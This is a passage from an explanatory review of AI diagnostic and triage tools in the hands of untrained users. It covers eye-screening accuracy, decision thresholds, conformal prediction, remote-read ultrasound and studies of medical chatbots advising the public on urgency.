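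The system flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. The trial was harder partly because clinic staff took the photographs and the reference standard drew on images the system never received. The system flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form, so the people it missed mostly had less dangerous disease.

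An all-clear covered only diabetic eye disease, which the system was built to find. The system did not flag 6 people with an enlarged optic disc cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, or 13 with signs that can indicate another disease of the retina. A specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed these signs. A patient could easily take "no diabetic eye disease detected" to mean that her eyes are healthy, so the wording needs to make clear that the system did not check for other eye diseases.

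Results from routine use vary widely. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites an evaluation of another system, EyeArt, which had a sensitivity of 95.7% for disease that needs referral across 30,405 screening episodes in England. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that IDx-DR's sensitivity in a Dutch diabetes programme was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. The photographs and the software's answers were the same, so the gap comes from how the two standards define disease that needs referral. A buyer who compares two products' sensitivities without checking the definitions could easily pick the worse one.

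*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* evaluated a system at a community health centre in India, where staff photographed 686 eyes. The system detected 78.9% of the eyes that needed referral, but only 9 of 34 eyes with diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina that can damage sight.

*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a 2026 study of 1,051 patients, found that the AI system missed none of the 25 who needed referral. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. None of the 25 had severe disease, so the study can't show how well the system detects it.

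The benefit of these systems depends on how many patients complete screening as well as on accuracy. A test with 87% sensitivity that everyone takes finds more disease than a perfect test that half of patients skip. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most of the evidence comes from accuracy studies rather than trials that measured patient outcomes. One randomized trial, which *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also cites, did measure whether young people with diabetes completed their screening, and all of those offered the autonomous system did.

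### Choosing a threshold

Most of these tools compute a score and give a positive output when it exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the tool miss more cases. If the user can't adjust for this with her own judgement, whoever sets the threshold has made the decision for her.

Suppose a patient has a probability $p$ of having the condition. If the tool clears her, the expected cost is $p \cdot C_{miss}$, where $C_{miss}$ is the harm of missing a case. If it flags her, the expected cost is $(1-p) \cdot C_{false}$, where $C_{false}$ is the harm of a false alarm. Flagging is better when

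$$p \cdot C_{miss} > (1-p) \cdot C_{false}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should flag anyone whose probability exceeds 1/20, or 5%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

In eye screening, a false alarm usually means an unnecessary appointment, while a miss can mean lost sight, so low thresholds make sense. The system in the 1,051-patient study flagged 271 people, only 25 of whom needed referral, or about ten unnecessary flags for each useful one. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that EyeArt also tended to overstate the severity of the disease, and attributes this to a design that prioritizes avoiding misses.

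The balance is different for a defibrillator, because a mistaken shock could stop a working heart. The device analyses the rhythm again every couple of minutes, so it can correct some misses, but a shock can't be undone. The repeat analyses are not independent, though, because software that misreads a rhythm once may well misread it again. In the Paris study, the nine missed rhythms came from only seven children.

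The formula also needs a calibrated probability, and a tool's score may not be one, especially in a new clinic.

### Tuberculosis software and limited tests

Programmes that use software to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis cannot always afford the threshold they would prefer. The software scores each X-ray, and people who score above the threshold take a slower, more expensive laboratory test on a sputum sample. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that programmes could use such software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over.

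WHO leaves the choice of threshold to each programme and has published a toolkit with its research programme TDR to help. A programme collects X-rays and laboratory results from local people, calculates the sensitivity, specificity and number of laboratory tests at each possible threshold, and chooses a threshold that fits its goals and budget. Local data matter because, for example, scars from earlier tuberculosis can raise the score of someone who is now well. Scores from different products are not interchangeable, and a new version of the same product may need a new threshold.

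As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people with symptoms come to a clinic, and 100 of them have tuberculosis.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Laboratory tests | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 60% | 455 | 95 | 5 |
| Middle | 90% | 75% | 315 | 90 | 10 |
| High | 70% | 92% | 142 | 70 | 30 |

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, testing is worthwhile only when the chance of illness is above 5%, which makes the middle threshold the best of the three. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 173 tests and finds 20 more cases, so the extra people tested have a 12% chance of being ill. Lowering it from middle to low adds 140 tests and finds 5 more cases, a chance of under 4%.

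Suppose the laboratory can do only 150 tests. If the clinic keeps the middle threshold and tests people in order of arrival until the tests run out, it will find about 43 cases. With the high threshold it will find 70. The middle threshold makes the software more sensitive, but the programme finds fewer cases because more of its tests go to people who are less likely to be ill.

Scarcity can go into the formula as an extra cost. If $\lambda$ is the value of a test to the next person who would have received it, testing is worthwhile when

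$$p > \frac{C_{false} + \lambda}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

If a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of 19, a $\lambda$ of 1 raises the threshold from 5% to 10%. When the laboratory gets more capacity, $\lambda$ falls and the threshold should fall too. A health worker who sees only "test" or "no test" can't know that "no test" may reflect a shortage of tests rather than her patient's good health. The programme should at least tell her when to send a patient back if symptoms persist.

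### What a refusal is worth

Refusing hard cases lowers a tool's error rate but also its coverage, the share of patients who get an answer, as the strict quality checks in Thailand did. The benefit depends on where the refused patients go.

Suppose a tool can read 80% of cases and has a sensitivity of 90% on those, and the condition is equally common among readable and unreadable cases. If the programme sends people with unreadable cases home, it finds 72% of everyone with the condition (90% of 80%). If it refers them all for another examination and that examination is perfect, it also finds the remaining 20%, bringing the total to 92%. The tool's advertised sensitivity is 90% in both situations. If only half of the people referred for unreadable cases attend, the programme finds 82%.

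The 2018 eye-screening trial allows the same calculation with real patients. The system gave no result for 33 people because of poor image quality, and 10 of them had more than mild disease. Including those 10, the trial had 208 such cases. Screening would catch 173 of them (83%) if everyone without a result went home, and 183 (88%) if all 33 were referred.

Referring every refused case is not always the right choice. If an unreadable image gives no information about the condition, the patient's chance of having it equals the prevalence. In a group with 2% prevalence, referring 2,000 people with unreadable images would find 40 cases, or one for every 50 referrals. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, referral is justified only when the chance of disease is above 5%, so it would be better to try the image again first. In the trial, 30% of the people without a result had the disease,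 so referral was clearly right.

A tool can also refuse because a patient's probability of having the condition is too high to clear her and too low to flag her. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 19, a false alarm a loss of 1 and sending the case to a remote reader a loss of 0.5. Clearing the patient then has the lowest expected loss if her probability is below 2.6%, and flagging her has the lowest if it is above 50%. Between those values, the tool should send the case to the remote reader. A larger loss for using the remote reader would narrow this range, and at 0.95 or more the tool should never refuse.

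All of this fails if the tool does not detect the cases it should refuse. At the Indian health centre, a human grader judged 50 of the 686 eyes impossible to grade from the photographs, and 21 of these had cataracts. The system correctly refused only about 4 of the 50 and gave a result for the rest. Its high coverage of 99.5% therefore includes eyes it should have refused. The image-quality checks and other fail-safe mechanisms in these devices need to be tested separately.

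### Conformal prediction and unfamiliar cases

Conformal prediction is a way to turn a model's scores into refusals with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any model and takes four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ cases whose true answers are known and which the model did not train on.
2. For each case, compute a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, and use the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest misfit score as the cut-off.
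4. For a new patient, list every answer whose misfit score would be no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. The new patient's list, $C(X)$, then contains her true answer, $Y$, with a probability of at least 90%:

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1-\alpha$$

The proof works by ranking the misfit scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. This holds even for a poor model, although a poor model will produce long lists. For a yes/no tool, a list containing both "normal" and "abnormal" amounts to a refusal.

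The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for someone who cannot check the answers, because it is an average over all patients, including those for whom the tool refuses to give a single answer. Suppose the guarantee allows 100 errors among 1,000 patients, and 400 of those patients get both answers on their lists. Those lists always contain the truth, so all 100 errors could fall among the other 600 patients. The error rate for users who see a single answer could then be 17%, not 10%.

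The average can also hide failures in a small group. At 2% prevalence, a tool that cleared everyone would satisfy a 90% guarantee even though it missed every sick patient. Developers can avoid this by choosing separate cut-offs for sick and healthy cases, which gives each group its own guarantee. They then need at least 19 sick cases to set the cut-off for a 95% guarantee, and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee.

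No version of the method protects patients who differ from the cases used to set the cut-off. A new camera, a different clinic or a change in who comes for screening can invalidate the guarantee without any sign on the screen.

A classifier can report high confidence even when an input is unlike anything in its training data. It usually divides its probability among a fixed list of answers, and the shares must add up to 100%. A heart-scan model given a picture of a kidney must still divide 100% between "normal" and "abnormal", and it may be very confident in one of them. A simple classifier draws a line between the two groups and turns distance from the line into a probability. If a case at some distance gets 90%, one twice as far away gets 98.8%, even if no training case was near it.

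Defibrillators have the same weakness. *A fatal combination of situs inversus, pregnancy and cardiac arrest* (Calle, De Leeuw and colleagues, 2016) describes a patient whose heartbeats produced unusually small waves. The AED delivered wrongful shocks, probably because it misclassified her fast rhythm as fibrillation. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) reports on a man with a slow, irregular rhythm. The device at first correctly withheld a shock, but his ventricles stopped beating for a time as the analysis continued, and it shocked him. A bystander could not have known in either case that the instruction was wrong.

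Developers can add a separate check that measures how much a new input differs from the training data. This check would probably flag the kidney image. It is less likely to flag a rare disease that looks like a common one, because the image itself is not unusual.

### Sending the images to a remote expert

A remote expert can catch some errors that neither the software nor the user would notice. The best-documented example with untrained operators concerns deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein that can travel to the lungs and kill. Ultrasound can detect it because a healthy vein flattens when the operator presses the probe against it, while a vein with a clot does not.

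*Artificial intelligence guided imaging as a tool to fill gaps* (Li, Enichen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Speranza and colleagues at 11 UK hospitals. Nurses without ultrasound training scanned 381 patients with suspected clots. A phone app showed the nurses where and when to press, and whether they had done it properly. Each patient also had a standard scan from a sonographer. Radiologists or emergency physicians read the nurses' images remotely, without knowing the result of the standard scan.

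The images were good enough for a diagnosis in 80% of patients. The remote readers had a sensitivity of 90% to 98% and a specificity of 74% to 100%. If 10% of patients have a clot, fewer than a third of positive readings would be correct at 74% specificity, while all of them would be correct at 100%.

The software could also give its own answer, which was much less accurate. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence-guided ultrasound lacks sufficient accuracy for deep vein thrombosis detection* summarises an analysis by Curry and colleagues of 294 patients at 11 UK hospitals, apparently from the same pilot. The software's sensitivity was 68%, below the target of 90%, and its specificity was 80%. When clinicians read the images remotely, sensitivity was 85%.

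The predictive values in that analysis imply that only about 30 patients had a clot, so the software missed about ten of them. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be from 49% to 83% for the software and from 65% to 96% for the clinicians. These ranges overlap, but it is plausible that clinicians miss fewer clots, since they can recognise a badly placed probe. Scanning was also difficult. The nurses had to repeat the 81% of first scans that failed, typically three times.

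The 85% is lower than the 90–98% that Li and colleagues give for remote readers. The two analyses included different numbers of patients and may have treated poor images differently. *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of deep vein thrombosis* reports that an earlier model for guiding non-specialists had a sensitivity between 82% and 96% in a 2021 study, which is also higher than the 68%.

The remote reader also needs to be able to refuse to give a diagnosis. The protocol for a later study, *AI-guided DVT diagnosis in primary care*, bars specialists from giving one if the images fall below a set quality score. At the 80% rate in the hospital study, one patient in five would still need a sonographer. This is much better than guessing, but a clinic that adopted the system because it had no sonographer would have to send those patients elsewhere.

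In July 2026 the FDA cleared the guidance software for use in the United States, with clinicians still reading every scan. The software vendor, RT Medical, says that in a study of 1,691 patients at 24 sites, images were adequate in 87.1% of cases, sensitivity was 92.9% and specificity was 97.1% (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Ultrasound Guidance Software on Vascular Imaging for DVT Evaluation*).

The median scan took 5 minutes 24 seconds and the median remote review 2 minutes 13 seconds. At that speed, one specialist could read about 27 scans an hour, far more than anyone could perform in person. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which only 24% of 79 US teaching hospitals had an ultrasound technician on site at night. Nurses can scan at any hour, but if the remote readers work only during the day, a patient who arrives at midnight will still wait until morning for an answer.

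## Chatbots that advise the public on urgency

People with a worrying symptom can ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

A chatbot depends much more on its user than a defibrillator does, since a defibrillator records its own signal and gives one spoken instruction at a time. The chatbot's user chooses which symptoms to mention, often without knowing which ones matter, and then has to work out what to do from a free-text answer. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a reply that combines self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. The medical content may be relevant, but a lay reader cannot easily tell what to do now.

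Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. Under-triage can delay treatment that would save a life, while over-triage mostly wastes time and money.

### An experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide how urgently to seek care in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, written as if the events were happening to them. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

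The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
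| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and its rate of doing so was up to 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, which was right in about 43% of all responses. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

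Participants' low scores on choosing an action are partly due to errors by the models. When given the full scenario, the models chose the right action 56% of the time on average, only 13 percentage points above the participants' score. The models nearly always identified a correct condition, so most of the participants' errors in naming conditions arose in their conversations with the models.

People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better.

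### Where the right answers were lost

In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 95% when they received the full scenario. Fewer than 35% of users named one in their final answer. At least half of the users who were told a relevant condition therefore left it out.

The first loss came largely from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

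Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about. The first reply was still dangerous, because those symptoms can also mean meningitis.

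The second loss came after the model made its suggestions. It suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 39% of those were right, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

A better model could suggest relevant conditions more often without making users more likely to keep them. Suppose a chatbot obtained every relevant detail from users and mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time, but users still kept only half of those suggestions. About 48% of their final answers would then include a relevant condition, which is no better than the control group's result. This estimate assumes that users get all their relevant answers from the chatbot.

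Some correct suggestions may fail because the user already has another explanation in mind. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to choose among three diagnoses for a described patient, then played them a spoken AI recommendation. Participants changed their choice 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted it. When the recommendation agreed, they almost never changed their choice and became more confident in it. The researchers scripted the recommendations and did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment cannot show whether people changed their minds at the right times. But it suggests that someone who thinks her headache is caused by stress will often keep that view after a chatbot disagrees.

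Lay people may also struggle to tell a good answer from a weaker one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated the quality of answers from three chatbots as clearly different, while ten lay people gave all three similar ratings. This is weak evidence because there were so few raters, but it fits the earlier finding by Xu and colleagues that written explanations made wrong predictions about moles more harmful.

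A few participants in the Oxford experiment did find ways to check the model's answers. One appears to have deliberately withheld a symptom, then used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. This method takes no medical training, but a wrong diagnosis may also fit the withheld symptom. Another participant noticed that the model had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone and directed it back to those symptoms.

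### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions, which are easy to run and score. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a standard set based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

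The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did considerably better than real people, choosing the right action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. Simulated patients still seem more realistic than tests with no conversation.

Simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios real users would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often, real users of the same model did so only about 2 or 3 points more often, and even that relationship was uncertain. There was no relationship for naming conditions. One likely reason is that the simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

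More varied simulated patients might do better. *SIM-UT* (2026) is a framework for testing triage chatbots, and organisations that run such chatbots helped to base its simulated users on the populations they serve. But simulated users with realistic descriptions may still not behave like real patients, who sometimes forget to mention a symptom or give up on a long answer.

The Oxford results also predate current models, which are much more capable. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and literature searches in October 2026 found no repeat of the experiment with newer models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit.

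The experiment's participants were also reading about an illness rather than suffering from one. Someone in pain is unlikely to forget where it hurts, but may be too frightened to read carefully. The experiment shows that a model can be capable of giving the right answer while its users still fail to reach it, but that gap could be quite different in size for ill people using today's chatbots.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

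OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The test involved no lay users. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes from 30 scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

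The researchers entered each vignette in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the correct level beforehand. They accepted only one answer for half of the vignettes, and the main results come from that half.

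| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Right | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% rated too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% rated not urgent enough |

The 51.6% figure made headlines, but the over-triage of minor complaints would affect many more people. It was less dangerous, since ChatGPT Health sent none of those patients to an emergency department. When the vignette included no test results, which most people asking from home don't have, ChatGPT Health advised 95% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, compared with 34% when results were included.

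The advice was sometimes affected by being told that a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where the physicians had accepted two levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted from its baseline in 13.3% of responses with such reassurance and 3.3% without it. Most of the shifted recommendations were still acceptable to the physicians. A real user could easily pass on such reassurance without expecting it to influence the answer.

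The tool also had an alert for people at risk of suicide, a banner with the number of a crisis line. In tests with 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for some or all variants of 4 vignettes and never for the other 10. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Users therefore cannot take the absence of a banner as a sign that they are safe.

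The tool's stated confidence was also little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the article, it averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette.

### Four vignettes behind the headline

The emergency figure comes from four vignettes about patients with either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each vignette had 16 variants, which gave 64 responses, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of them.

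Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. About two weeks later, the researchers separately tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and the tool was right in all 128 responses. Counting those responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the tool under-triages real emergencies, because that depends on how common each kind of emergency is among the people who ask. One of the journal's reviewers similarly objected that the 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if changing the patient's race or sex hardly affects the answer.

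In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 vignettes through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only one variant of each vignette but changed the format. The table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes rated the case as less than an emergency. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and the ranges show where they disagreed.

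| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, patient's wording, free-text answer | Six models, patient's wording, one-letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
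| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

In a fourth format, the researchers kept the original wording but removed the instructions about how to answer, and the six models under-triaged 35%.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the six models' under-triage rate of 17% should be compared with 25% for ChatGPT Health, rather than 52%, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four vignettes in the variant they used. That comparison makes the tool look better than it should, because on the asthma vignette with symptoms only, it recommended the emergency department in just one of 16 variants, which was the one they used. ChatGPT Health seems to have consistently tended to rate this asthma patient as less than an emergency.

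It is less clear whether that was a mistake. Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay care for these patients. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not consider the asthma case an emergency, because the patient could speak in full sentences. The reference standard for this patient is therefore disputed, and most of the headline finding depends on it.

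### How the form of the answer changes the score

The original test instructed ChatGPT Health to pick a letter from A to D, to use only the information in the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Ordinary users don't give these instructions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that this format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. On 17 scenarios they wrote themselves, five models scored 6.4 points higher with natural messages than with the exam format.

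On an asthma case from that set, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 responses in the first format and 25 in the second, while two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

The latest revision withdraws the general claim. The researchers used the original 60 vignettes and changed one thing at a time. Accuracy was 81.8% in the exam format, 78.7% with natural messages and free-text answers, and 84.4% with natural messages and one-letter answers. Forcing a one-letter answer can therefore make a model look worse or better, depending on the case.

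The free-text answers on the emergency vignettes explain much of the difference. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she could not check them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded this advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Every free-text answer counted as under-triage had that label.

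A physician reviewed a sample of 23 free-text answers and rated 20 as safe. The ketoacidosis advice is probably good for a patient who follows the whole plan, and it sends anyone who cannot measure her blood sugar to hospital. But a patient who stops reading at "be seen today" may wait for an appointment. Such conditional advice is typical, since about 60% of all the free-text answers made urgent care depend on information that the model did not have. The Oxford participants had difficulty picking out the right suggestions, which is a reason to doubt that everyone would follow a plan with several conditions.

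The six models also did not include ChatGPT Health. The researchers reached them through the interface that programmers use, and *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points out that a consumer product may add its own instructions, tools and safeguards to the same underlying model. The results show that the format can change the measured rate greatly, but not what rate ChatGPT Health would have had in another format.

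### Conversations with people who are ill

OpenAI objected to the test on similar grounds. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because the test did not match how conversations usually go. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company also said it had designed the tool for ongoing conversations in which users ask follow-up questions and add context.

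The objection is a fair criticism of the 52% figure, but it does not show that conversation would lower it. Participants in the Oxford experiment could talk to the models for as long as they liked, and many still left out important symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue instead that real performance is unlikely to be better, because real users give less complete information than the vignettes did. That does not follow either, because a chatbot can ask for the missing information.

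Chatbots seem to be much more accurate when they ask users for more information. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study in which 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, either using a doctor's standard list of questions or choosing their own. These four were on average about 28% more accurate. An answer counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. Accuracy was about the same whether the chatbot used the standard questions or chose its own.

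This is the closest of these studies to real use, but the researchers scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not how urgent people thought their problem was or what they did about it. They could score the list only for the 1,228 people, about 9% of the total, who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Some reported it at the start of the study, and knowing it may have helped them describe their symptoms.

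Another design uses a separate reasoning engine, rather than the language model, to judge urgency. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compare a questionnaire and a chat interface made by their employer, Infermedica, that share one such engine. A fixed engine should be easier to test than free conversation, but the chat interface still has to record the symptoms correctly and the user still has to act on the result.

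| | Who described the symptoms | Could the chatbot get answers to its questions? | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public, from a written scenario | Yes | The person's choice of action and named conditions |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Clinicians | No | ChatGPT Health's choice of urgency |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Clinicians, with some vignettes reworded as a patient might write | No | Other models' advice on urgency |
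| Breda and colleagues | People with their own symptoms | Yes | The chatbot's list of diagnoses |

None of the four studies measured whether ill people sought the right care after asking a chatbot, so it is hard to say how cautious the public should be. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes from the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies that patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The Oxford results support him on diagnosis, since people did better with their usual sources than with a chatbot. They judged urgency equally badly with either, so giving up the chatbot would not by itself have improved their choices.

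The Mount Sinai researchers give narrower advice. They tell people with worsening or concerning symptoms, such as chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state, to seek medical care directly instead of relying only on a chatbot. A person can follow that rule without judging whether the chatbot's answer is right, and it would have applied to the asthma patient.

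## Testing a tool with the people who will use it

Studies of scans and photographs, like the chatbot studies, differ in what they measure. The evidence for a tool can be ranked in five levels, and each higher level covers more of what happens in real use.

| Rung | What researchers measure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | How often the model is right on stored images or written cases | Real users may supply worse input |
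| Input quality | How often users collect usable input | The model may misread it |
| Accuracy in the user's hands | How often the whole procedure gives the right answer | Users may misunderstand or ignore the answer |
| Decisions | What users and patients do after the answer | Care may come too late or not help |
| Patient outcomes | Whether people live longer or stay healthier | The result may not hold elsewhere |

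The heart-scan studies that counted a scan as a success if experts could interpret it are on the second rung. Bean and colleagues' experiment is on the fourth, although its participants were not ill.

A tool can lose much of its benefit between testing on stored images and use in the field. Suppose a study on stored images reports that a tool detects 95% of disease. In the field, 90 of every 100 sick patients get a usable scan, the tool flags 90% of those, users refer 80% of the patients it flags, and 70% of those referred attend. Of the 100 sick patients, the tool then flags 81, users refer 65, and 45 reach a doctor.

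Even with results from the higher rungs, researchers need measurements from the lower ones to work out, for example, why patients in a trial did no better. Bean and colleagues could trace most errors in naming conditions to the conversations only because they had also tested the models alone.

### How far up the evidence goes

Wadie's review of AI in portable imaging covers 20 studies with about 78,000 patients in 15 countries. Three studies reported only accuracy, thirteen also reported process outcomes such as time to diagnosis, and four recorded what clinicians did after seeing the AI's answer. None measured patient outcomes, although several enrolled thousands of patients in working programmes that could have tracked those outcomes.

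Process outcomes are useful to a clinic, but a quick answer can still be wrong, and the user can still ignore it. One of the four studies that recorded clinical actions had no reference standard, so it could not establish whether the AI's answers were right.

The wider literature probably has even less evidence on the upper rungs, because the review accepted only tools that researchers had tested in point-of-care settings. The reviewers read 161 papers in full and excluded 108 because the study lacked such a test, was retrospective, or developed a device without putting it into clinical use.

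The accuracy figures are also less reliable than they look. Wadie rates 14 of the 20 studies as having a high or very high risk of bias. The most common problem was verification bias, which arises when patients with a positive result are more likely to get the reference test. For example, if a tool flags 160 of the 200 sick people it screens, and only flagged people get the reference test, the researchers will find only those 160 and may report a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 80%.

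Researchers can avoid this without testing everyone. If they also test a random 5% of the people the tool cleared, they will find on average 2 of the 40 missed cases, which they can multiply by 20 to estimate the total. An estimate from two cases is very rough, but it includes the missed cases.

One study in the review, by Berg and colleagues in Mexico, shows how much accuracy a tool can lose between the first rung and the third. The software assessed ultrasound images of breast lumps. On images that specialists took with standard equipment, it had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 79%. When research coordinators with 30 minutes of training used portable devices, sensitivity fell to 86% and specificity to 33%. At the study's cancer rate of 7.4%, the chance that a positive result is right would drop from 26% to 9%. The operator and the equipment changed together, so the comparison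 can't show which contributed more to the drop in accuracy.

### A model from laboratory testing

Regulators of laboratory tests dealt with untrained operators long before medical AI became common. Under a US law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), a clinic can obtain a "certificate of waiver" if it runs only simple tests with an insignificant risk of a wrong result. FDA's *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020) explains how a manufacturer can show that a test qualifies. The recommendations are nonbinding and cover laboratory tests on samples such as blood and urine, not imaging software or chatbots, but they are a detailed example of how to validate a device for people who cannot check its results.

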